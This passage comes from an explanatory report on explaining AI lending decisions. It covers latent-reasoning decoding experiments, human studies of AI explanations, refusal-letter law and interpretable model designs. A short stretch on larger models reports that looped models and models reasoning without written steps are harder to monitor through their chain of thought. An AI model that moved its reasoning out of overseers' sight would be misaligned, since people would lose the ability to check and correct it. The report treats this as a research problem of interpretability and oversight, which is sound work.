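The good scores on the puzzles therefore seem to come from how the models were trained. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, with written reasoning or through latent steps, so that all three modes shared the same training. On the logic problems, the accuracy of direct and latent answers differed by at most 0.4 points. Even on arithmetic, latent steps were clearly better than direct answers in only one of the four models. That result may understate the value of latent steps, because these models were worse at using them than models trained only for that mode.

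These results contradict Hao and colleagues' account of how Coconut solves the puzzles. When they made the model continue in words after one or two latent steps, it gave some probability to several possible next categories, so they concluded that it was exploring several paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the most probable category was already the model's final answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, whom they cite, found that models trained from scratch to reason latently do search in parallel, but that ordinary language models later adapted to latent reasoning do not.

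### Decoding the missing steps

Only arithmetic needed the latent steps, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode those steps. They applied the logit lens to each latent vector and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. One problem asked how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top numbers across the vectors included 30, 40 and 70, the two products and their sum.

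A program then searched for each problem's known solution, working back from the answer to every earlier number that led to it. It found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right, depending on the model. For comparison, it looked for five random solutions to other problems and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time.

The search counted numbers from the question as available even if they did not appear in the latent vectors. Without this allowance, the rate fell to 65% for the Coconut version of GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the other three models, which mostly stored intermediate results. Longer solutions were also harder to find. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the rate dropped from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

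For wrong answers, the program found the expected steps only 24% to 36% of the time. A low rate is partly unavoidable, because the expected steps lead to the right answer and a model that made a mistake has usually done something else. In one problem, Bailey receives a $5 weekly allowance for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so the starting amount must have been $60. The latent vectors contained the correct total for the allowance, 40, but 140 then scored higher than 60. The model had apparently added the allowance to the $100 instead of subtracting it.

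A second method, which can be used without knowing the solution, lists the sums and products that could have produced each decoded number. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded number changes as predicted. In one example, the decoded number 17 could have come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. The first formula passed all three checks and the second passed one, so a formula that fits only by chance can pass under a lenient standard.

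For correct answers from the Coconut version of GPT-2, this method found a full chain of steps 93% of the time if each step had to pass one check, and 67% of the time if each had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which may explain its mistakes.

A developer could treat a failure to decode the model's hidden reasoning as a warning that the answer may be wrong. This warning is less useful to a rejected applicant, who most needs an explanation when the rejection was a mistake.

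Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that finding a step in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model used it. They cite an experiment in which Cywiński and colleagues replaced activations in a CODI model and confirmed that, for simple three-step problems, the model needed the intermediate results they had decoded.

### Editing the latent steps

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues trained a linear map to turn latent vectors into the activations a model has at the end of each written step. The map brought the two much closer together, which suggests they contain similar information. But its output is another vector, which someone would still have to translate into words. When Chang and colleagues read the latent vectors directly as tokens, the top token was right 38%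 of the time.

They then edited the latent vectors to see whether the answers changed.

| Change to the latent steps | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7 |
| Turn an early one towards a vector from a similar solved problem | 21.5 |
| Push an early one towards the correct answer | 24.1 |
| Replace them all with those from another problem | 2.5 |

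Chang and colleagues found that nearly 90% of answers stayed the same after they removed every latent step. This is evidence against their conclusion that the latent vectors faithfully encode the reasoning and that the early ones are critical. Substituting reasoning from another problem changed 95% of answers when the reasoning was written, but 2.5% when it was latent. The targeted edits show that someone can steer a model through these vectors, but not that the model had been using them to reason.

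Small edits of this kind also raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in every combination of model and task tested. The paper gives no margins of error for these small gains. On the main arithmetic test, the reported accuracies are identical to those for the data used to tune the edits, so part of that gain may come from tuning.

### Larger models and problems without a known solution

The decoding results come from favourable conditions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used models with at most about a billion parameters and six latent steps, on problems needing only a few lines of arithmetic. The reasoning models that Young tested typically generated between 800 and 3,800 tokens per question. These experiments do not show whether a few latent vectors could replace reasoning of that length, or whether a decoder could recover it from them.

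The advantage of latent steps also seems to shrink as models grow. Hao and colleagues found that, compared with direct answers, Coconut raised accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% in an 8-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models are harder to adapt because they have had more training on text. Model size had mixed effects on decoding the latent steps. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama, the share of solutions they could verify barely changed for CODI but fell by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut.

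Both methods also train models on the correct written steps, which probably explains why the latent steps look so much like them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that decoding may fail for a model that learns latent reasoning from the start. Lu and colleagues, whom they cite, found some evidence for this in a *looped* model, which passes each token through the same layers several times before producing an output. When they applied the logit lens to it, they found little sign of step-by-step reasoning. This could soon matter for widely used systems. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model.

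Ordinary models are also getting better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

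A loan decision has no official solution to search for, but the bank could still use the second decoding method to check the arithmetic. If the bank changes the applicant's income and the decoded debt ratio changes as predicted, the model has probably calculated the ratio. But many important steps, such as deciding that a ratio is too high for someone with a short credit history, are not calculations that a program can list and check.

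Checking would also use up the time saved by reasoning in hidden states. Three checks on each of three steps require nine more runs. At the speed Hao and colleagues measured for Coconut, those runs would take about 0.8 seconds, three times as long as writing the reasoning out. A natural language autoencoder would be even less efficient, since it would write about 3,000 tokens to describe six latent steps that replaced about 30 tokens of text. The bank could keep most of the savings by decoding only a sample of decisions, but it has to give reasons to every applicant it refuses.

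## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Loan officers may use the bank's explanations when they decide with the model's advice, and applicants receive them after a refusal. In experiments, people usually decide better with a model's prediction than without it, but adding an explanation helps little on average. Applicants can receive reasons that describe the model accurately but don't help them get a loan.

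### Separating the explanation from the prediction

If the bank's officers make the final decision after seeing the model's score, the bank has to compare three groups to find out whether explanations help them: officers who work alone, officers who see only the score, and officers who see the score with an explanation. Without the second group, the bank would attribute the score's effect to the explanation.

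In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested all three situations with ten clinicians, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with a model's prediction, and 14.3 days with the prediction and an explanation. The prediction accounted for 7.8 days of the 9.2-day improvement, and the other 1.4 could easily be chance. Without the prediction-only stage, the whole improvement would have been attributed to explainable AI.

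The bank should also measure the model's accuracy on its own. In the ultrasound study, the model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

*Over-reliance* means following the model when it is worse than one's own judgement, and *under-reliance* means ignoring it when it is better. A good explanation would reduce both by convincing officers when the model is right and alerting them when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Suppose the model is right about 80% of applicants. If explanations raise the officers' accuracy by 2 points on those applicants and lower it by 8 points on the rest, their overall accuracy stays the same.

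### Two early experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the model's prediction. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others.

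People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at anticipating its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who were shown an eight-feature model as a black box, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

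This is probably because the weights distracted people from the odd layout. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the model better in an experiment where everyone gave their own estimate first. The bank could likewise flag unusual applications and have officers record a decision before they see the score.

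These experiments tested a readable model rather than a post hoc explanation. They still matter for explanation tools because even completely faithful weights made a serious mistake harder to catch.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In all eight, the model alone did better than the people it was helping, so an explanation could improve results just by persuading people to defer to the model. In one study, people could spot fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model scored 87.0%.

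They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 users. The users judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that mattered most to the prediction. Everyone who had the model's help also saw how confident it was.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence scored 89%, so they and the model corrected some of each other's mistakes. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other two tasks, explanations also had no significant benefit over showing only the prediction and its confidence.

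The averages combined opposite effects. Explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right. When the model was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions but raised it on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the model's mistakes there for themselves.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. This made people agree with the model less often in those cases, but it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

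### Meta-analyses of 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had a prediction and an explanation did better than unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, and better than people who had only the prediction by 0.09. If the accuracy of the bank's officers has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the prediction and explanation together would add about five points, with the explanation accounting for less than one.

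Even that estimate may be too high. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. The benefit did not differ reliably between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples.

Haag's studies mostly concern older kinds of model. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

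Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in studies where the AI gave explanations. This result is more favourable to explanations than Haag's, but it is weaker evidence because it compares different studies, and the systems that gave explanations may also have been better or the tasks easier. They treat the benefit of explanations as a hypothesis for future experiments. They found a similar association in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

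### Trials in medicine

Results from medical studies are also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review published in 2026, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a more favourable result, with better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. But some of these gains may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. For example, it cites an increase in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included both.

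One of the clearer successes involved skin cancer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared the diagnoses 76 dermatologists made when they saw only an AI's prediction with those they made when they also saw an explanation. With explanations, their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cancers and harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

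Individual responses varied just as much in the ultrasound study. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing that Nicolson and colleagues measured beforehand, including experience, predicted who they would be. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. A bank would still be wise to test explanations on its own officers, because another study's average may not apply to them.

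The format of an explanation may also affect whether it helps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) reports a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments with language-model explanations in different formats. In its summary of the study, the university hospital LMU Klinikum (2026) recommends step-by-step explanations because they can expose the AI's assumptions and help doctors question its advice. Short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence. Lenders' refusal letters are also bare lists, although the applicants who read them are not deciding whether to follow the model.

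### When a convincing explanation does harm

Bansal and colleagues' law questions come close to directly testing convincing but unfaithful explanations. No automated tool could explain the model's answers reasonably well, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations, shortening those in a test-preparation book for correct answers and making up supporting arguments in the same style for wrong ones. None of this text was based on how the model chose its answers.

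When the model's answer was wrong, people did worse after reading the argument for it than after seeing only the model's confidence. They tended to do better when the answer was right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The harm therefore fell on the cases the model got wrong, which matters in lending because each wrong decision affects a different applicant.

The experiment doesn't show that faithful explanations would have been safer. LIME's highlights, which do depend on the model, had the same harmful effect on the beer reviews. Both kinds of explanation presented only the case for the model's answer.

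Radiologists face a similar risk. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study from Seoul National University Hospital. Good rationales from language models encouraged readers to accept correct advice, but could also make them rely too much on wrong advice. Readers with more expertise were somewhat less prone to this.

Explanations may also fail to protect people from a bad model. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

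Explanations that give both sides of the argument may help users reject wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users accepted fewer wrong answers when they read points for and against the model's answer than when they read a summary of its reasoning. The summary was the most harmful explanation tested for users who thought they could solve a problem given more time. The bank could show its officers the strongest evidence against each of the model's recommendations. Bansal and colleagues' experience suggests this might reduce blind agreement without making the officers more accurate.

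### From the score to the letter

Applicants need different things from an explanation than the people who decide whether to follow the model. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) describe three purposes of US refusal notices: to reveal discrimination, to let applicants correct mistakes in their records, and to show them how to qualify in future. The researchers tested the last on public lending data.

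One case shows how a letter can go wrong. A boosted-tree model trained on data about 120,268 borrowers predicted that an applicant would not repay. A lender following common practice would take the four features with the largest SHAP values, turn each into a standard phrase and put those phrases in the letter.

For this applicant, the four features included age, which nobody can change, and the share of available credit in use, where no reduction would have changed the decision. The other two didn't offer a way to get approved either. Only two features, monthly income and having several lines of credit, could have led to approval on their own, and neither was among SHAP's top four.

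The letter could still be accurate, because SHAP compares a score with the average, not with the cut-off. Suppose the applicant who scored 38 when she needed 55 had credit use that lowered her score by 12 points compared with the average applicant, and an income that lowered it by only 3. Using less credit might raise her score to 50, which is still too low. A slightly higher income might move her onto different branches of several trees and add 18 points, taking her to 56. The letter would be correct to list credit use above income, even though only the change in income would get her the loan.

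Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval:

μⱼ = (changes to feature *j* that lead to approval) / (all feasible changes to feature *j*).

Suppose a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for another loan. The model would approve her if she had two loans or none, but not if she had one. Two of the three possible reductions would get her approved, so her number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always get her approved, so it scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she cannot change it. Computing these scores requires only running the model on altered applications and having rules about which changes are possible.

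The table shows how often the usual letters could have helped refused applicants in the FICO home-equity data. All figures are percentages of the applicants each model refused.

| Refused applicants | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Could qualify by changing one feature | 41.0 | 25.3 |
| Could qualify only by changing several | 36.8 | 21.6 |
| Could not qualify by any feasible change | 22.2 | 53.1 |
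| SHAP's reasons included a change that would work alone | 22.7 | 17.7 |
| LIME's reasons included a change that would work alone | 7.3 | 6.8 |

With logistic regression, 77.3% of the SHAP letters named no feature that the applicant could have changed by itself to qualify. This was partly because 59% of the applicants had no such feature. Among the 41% who did, SHAP named at least one for about 55%, and LIME for about 18%. SHAP did much worse on a German credit dataset. Nearly three quarters of the people refused by logistic regression could have qualified by changing one feature, but SHAP's four reasons never included such a feature.

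Replacing the opaque model with a readable one, such as logistic regression, would not be enough to fix the letters. The boosted trees left many more applicants without any way to qualify than logistic regression did in the FICO data, but not in the other two datasets. Omitting features that nobody can change, such as age, helped only a little. With logistic regression on the FICO data, omitting them raised the share of SHAP letters with a useful reason from 22.7% to 29.7%.

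Some letters could mislead applicants. One applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the only change to income that would have led to approval was a *decrease* of at least $581. If a lender turned "monthly income" into the common phrase "income insufficient", the letter would wrongly suggest that earning more would help. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%, so reducing their credit use too far could lead to another refusal.

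Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from applicants who could not qualify whatever they changed, and alerting developers or regulators instead. This would avoid false hope, but US lenders have to give those applicants reasons too. It would also remove information that can help applicants detect discrimination and errors. An applicant can't use her age to improve her score, but she would want to know that it counted against her if she suspected age discrimination. A late payment she can't undo may turn out to be a mistake in her file. The bank could serve all three purposes by listing the reasons for the low score and, separately, any changes that would have led to approval.

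### What the law requires

Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be faithful to the model, but they don't have to be complete or tell applicants how to qualify. Under its official interpretation, the lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Both methods resemble SHAP in comparing the applicant with an average. The comparison is exact on a scorecard, but in a model with interactions it depends on how the tool divides the factors' joint effects among them.

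As of December 2026, the consumer bureau's 2022 circular on complex models remains withdrawn. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the circular was the bureau's most direct statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from doing so.

The bureau has also cut back Regulation B itself. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October 2026 over the removal or narrowing of three of its protections. The bureau's 2025 proposal for these changes concerned unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and did not change the duty to give reasons.

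Applicants' rights can also depend on where the data came from. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. It adds that if a lender refuses a borrower after checking her rental history, and that history came from a credit reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute mistakes.

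EU law requires explanations of automated decisions to be faithful and understandable. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right.

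The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is closer to a counterfactual explanation or a responsiveness score than to a list of SHAP values. The Court did not decide how closely an approximate explanation must match the model. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

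These rules might still apply to the bank even if an officer signed off each refusal. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a person or organisation makes based on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring systems. A bank using such a system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require a faithful account of the model's computation, though a false reason could hardly count as meaningful. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a loan officer makes a real decision with the model's help.

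The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the main duties for high-risk credit systems to December 2027. As proposed, it leaves the date of Article 86 unchanged. However, it also postpones the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect on its loans until December 2027.

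## Models that are interpretable in whole or in part

The bank could also build a model that is interpretable in whole or in part, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. For tabular data, a fully interpretable model often predicts repayment about as well as an opaque one. Where it doesn't, the bank can split the cases between an interpretable model and an opaque one, or use a model that first predicts named concepts and then predicts repayment from them. Developers have also trained language models under constraints that make their workings easier to interpret. Except for the fully interpretable model, all these designs leave some of the computation opaque.

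### Rules for the easy cases

Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, start with an opaque model that the bank already has and put a short set of rules in front of it. The system approves anyone who meets an approval rule and refuses anyone else who meets a refusal rule. The opaque model decides the remaining cases. The algorithm that finds the rules needs only the applicants' data, the opaque model's outputs and the true outcomes, so it works even if a supplier keeps the model secret. It looks for the rule set *R* that minimises

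(error rate of the whole system) + α₁ × (number of conditions in *R*) − α₂ × (share of cases that *R* covers).

Wang and Lin call the share of cases that the rules cover the system's *transparency*. Suppose the penalty per condition, α₁, is 0.005 and the weight on transparency, α₂, is 0.1. A rule with two conditions then adds a penalty of 0.01, and covering another 20% of applicants adds a reward of 0.02. Adding the rule is worthwhile if it raises the overall error rate by less than one percentage point, which means fewer than five extra mistakes per hundred applicants it covers. A bank that wants to explain more of its decisions can raise α₂.

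Suppose the rules cover 60% of applicants and are right about 92% of them, while the opaque model is right about 82% of the rest. The system's accuracy is

0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 82% = 88%.

If the opaque model were also 92% accurate on the applicants the rules cover, using it for every applicant would also give 88% accuracy. The rules would then give the bank exact explanations for 60% of its decisions without any loss of accuracy. If the opaque model were 94% accurate on those applicants, using the rules would lower overall accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

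The other 40% of applicants, who are harder to judge, get no explanation from the rules. About 12 decisions in every 100 are wrong, and about seven of those come from the opaque model. But the bank always knows whether the rules or the opaque model made a decision. This partly answers Rudin's objection that an applicant cannot tell whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones.

Wang and Lin tested the method on four tables. The accuracies below are percentages, and the readable models are trees and rule sets with fewer than 30 rules.

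| Prediction | Best opaque model | Best tree or rule set | Effect of letting rules cover more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 86.2 | 85.0 | Almost no loss up to about half the cases |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4 | 88.6 | Slight gain up to about 80%, then a rapid fall |
| Use of a coupon | 77.4 | 67.8 | Steady loss |
| Whether police frisk someone they stop | 70.2 | 67.9 | Steady loss |

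The method works well when a few rules can cover many cases. In one income model, two rules covered 71.6% of people, and overall accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 85.6% for the opaque model alone. One rule predicted a low income for people under 42 who worked less than 40 hours a week, had no capital gains and were not married to a civilian.

Both rules in that model predicted low incomes, so every prediction of a high income came from the opaque model. Similarly, if a bank's rules covered only approvals, they would explain none of the refusals for which the law requires reasons. The objective rewards coverage of any kind, so the bank would have to change it to give more credit for covering refusals.

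Wang and Lin also built a version that uses a weighted sum with two cut-offs. For example, a bank could approve applicants who score above 65 on a readable scorecard, refuse those below 45 and send the rest to the opaque model. On the income data, the weighted sum decided 39.0% of cases, and the system as a whole was 86.1% accurate.

A hybrid is useful only if it improves on the best fully readable model. In heart disease data from 12,907 patients, a linear model with 19 features had a higher AUC than some of the hybrids, even though it covered every patient and the hybrids covered only some. In consumer credit, readable models are already nearly as accurate as the best opaque ones, so a hybrid can improve accuracy only slightly.

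The hybrid also doesn't remove the need for post hoc tools. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, suggests using the hybrid as a first step and applying an explanation tool to the cases that reach the opaque model. The bank would then need that tool for its most difficult decisions.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Rules work on columns that already mean something to a lender. For text and images, designers can instead have a network score a set of named concepts and base its prediction on those scores. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe this design, the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020:

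input → concept scores → prediction.

Suppose the bank's network reads an application and scores three concepts from 0 to 1. The bank then calculates

credit score = 90 − 40 × (heavy debts) − 30 × (unstable income) − 20 × (short credit history).

The refused applicant's concept scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.65, so she loses 36, 3 and 13 points and ends up with 38. The bank can name heavy debts and a short credit history in its letter, and anyone can check the sum. However, the network that scored her 0.9 for heavy debts is still opaque, so the bank would need another tool to find out why it gave that score.

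The design also needs more data than usual, because someone has to label the training cases for every concept as well as for the final outcome. Training then penalises the network for both wrong concept scores and wrong predictions.

The second penalty can cause *concept leakage*, in which a concept score includes information about something other than the concept it is named after. Suppose applicants from one district default more often, for reasons that none of the three concepts covers. Training may lead the network to score them 0.2 higher on "unstable income" than other people with equally steady jobs. They each lose six points because of where they live, but their letters list unstable income as the reason. The usual check on concept scores could miss this, because a score that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 still counts as "no" if the cut-off is 0.5.

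Madsen and colleagues use leakage to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. The bank's explanation is *causally* faithful, because lowering the score for unstable income changes the result by exactly the amount calculated from the formula. It is not *semantically* faithful, because the name "unstable income" does not fully describe what the score contains. The bank needs both kinds because its refusal letter includes that name.

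Koh and colleagues prevented this kind of leakage by training the two steps separately. The final step learned from the true concept labels, so errors in predicting the outcome could not alter the concept scores. But the model then loses any useful information the concepts leave out. To recover accuracy, later designs loosened the bottleneck or added unnamed concepts to carry what the named ones miss, so the regained performance usually depends on information that nobody has named.

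### Transformers with very few connections

OpenAI has tried to simplify a language model's entire computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 remained. With so few connections per neuron, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

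They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activity. At their target loss of 0.15, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance, which confirms that the model relied on it.

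One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and, if the average is high, closes two brackets, as for a list inside another list. From this explanation, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made the error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

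People have interpreted only small parts of models this closely. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they seemed simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. They could only partly interpret the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Even the six main channels of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account left out components with another 1,217.

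Others can study the models because OpenAI released their weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This extends the evidence beyond three selected circuits, but explaining weights individually, like explaining single neurons, does not show how they work together.

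Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. If an ordinary model cost the bank one cent per application, an equally capable sparse one would cost $1 to $10. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

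They also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. A sparse model used this way is an explanation layer, so the bank would again have to check that it matches the model that makes the decisions.

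### A concept layer in an 8-billion-parameter model

The company Guide Labs chose a less demanding constraint and applied it to a much larger model. It released Steerling-8B in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Most of it is an ordinary transformer, but it fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right. Just before the output, a concept layer rewrites the transformer's vector as a sum of three parts. The score for each possible token is therefore exactly

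contribution of labelled concepts + contribution of discovered concepts + residual.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model with about 33,000 labelled concepts and 100,000 discovered during training. A residual holds whatever the concepts fail to capture. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the concept layer is part of the model that produces the answer, and the developers train it together with the rest of the model.

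To get the labels, Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas that tagged about 11 billion passages of training text. In a small blind test, people rated Atlas's concept names 3.98 out of 5 for fit with the evidence, and human-written names 3.50. The first and longest stage of training then took 320 graphics processors about three weeks.

The table compares Steerling-8B with opaque models of similar size. Training computation is relative to Steerling's. One score is the average percentage on a set of tests before the developers trained each model to follow instructions, and the other is the average on a different set after that training.

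| Model | Training computation | Base model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues call the base model competitive because it comes within about 10% of the other models' average with less computation. The instruction-following version, which is what a bank would use, does worse, scoring 21 points below LLaDA, which also fills in masked tokens. The concept layer may not be the cause, since Madsen and colleagues also report training on too little mathematics and code and masking too much of the text late in training. All these competitors date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's best models are far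 ahead of them.

Comparing models that differ only in the concept layer gives a better estimate of how much that layer reduces accuracy. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reports training such pairs in three sizes and finding small differences in accuracy, which were especially small between the larger models. The paper describes interpretability as a "fixed tax" that doesn't grow with the model. Madsen and colleagues reached the same conclusion from more pairs.

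The evidence for small models is good, but it is less certain to hold for large ones. Madsen and colleagues' curves imply that models with the layer will eventually overtake those without it, which is hard to believe because the layer is a constraint. The likely reason for this result, as they recognise, is that the layer handicaps the smallest models most. It makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. They also used smaller models to predict Steerling-8B's loss, but the prediction was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72. On the illustrative curve used earlier to convert loss into computation, with their estimated minimum loss of 1.94, that gap equals a nearly threefold difference in training computation. The forecast is therefore too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss of efficiency at this size.

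### How much of Steerling a person can read

Madsen and colleagues report that labelled and discovered concepts together account for 89% of the contributions to the instruction-following model's outputs. Suppose the score for "no" gets 2 points from labelled concepts, 5 from discovered ones and 1 from the residual. The concepts' share is 7/8, or 87.5%, but only a quarter of the total comes from concepts that had a name before training. Someone has to name the discovered concepts afterwards, as with the features in a sparse autoencoder.

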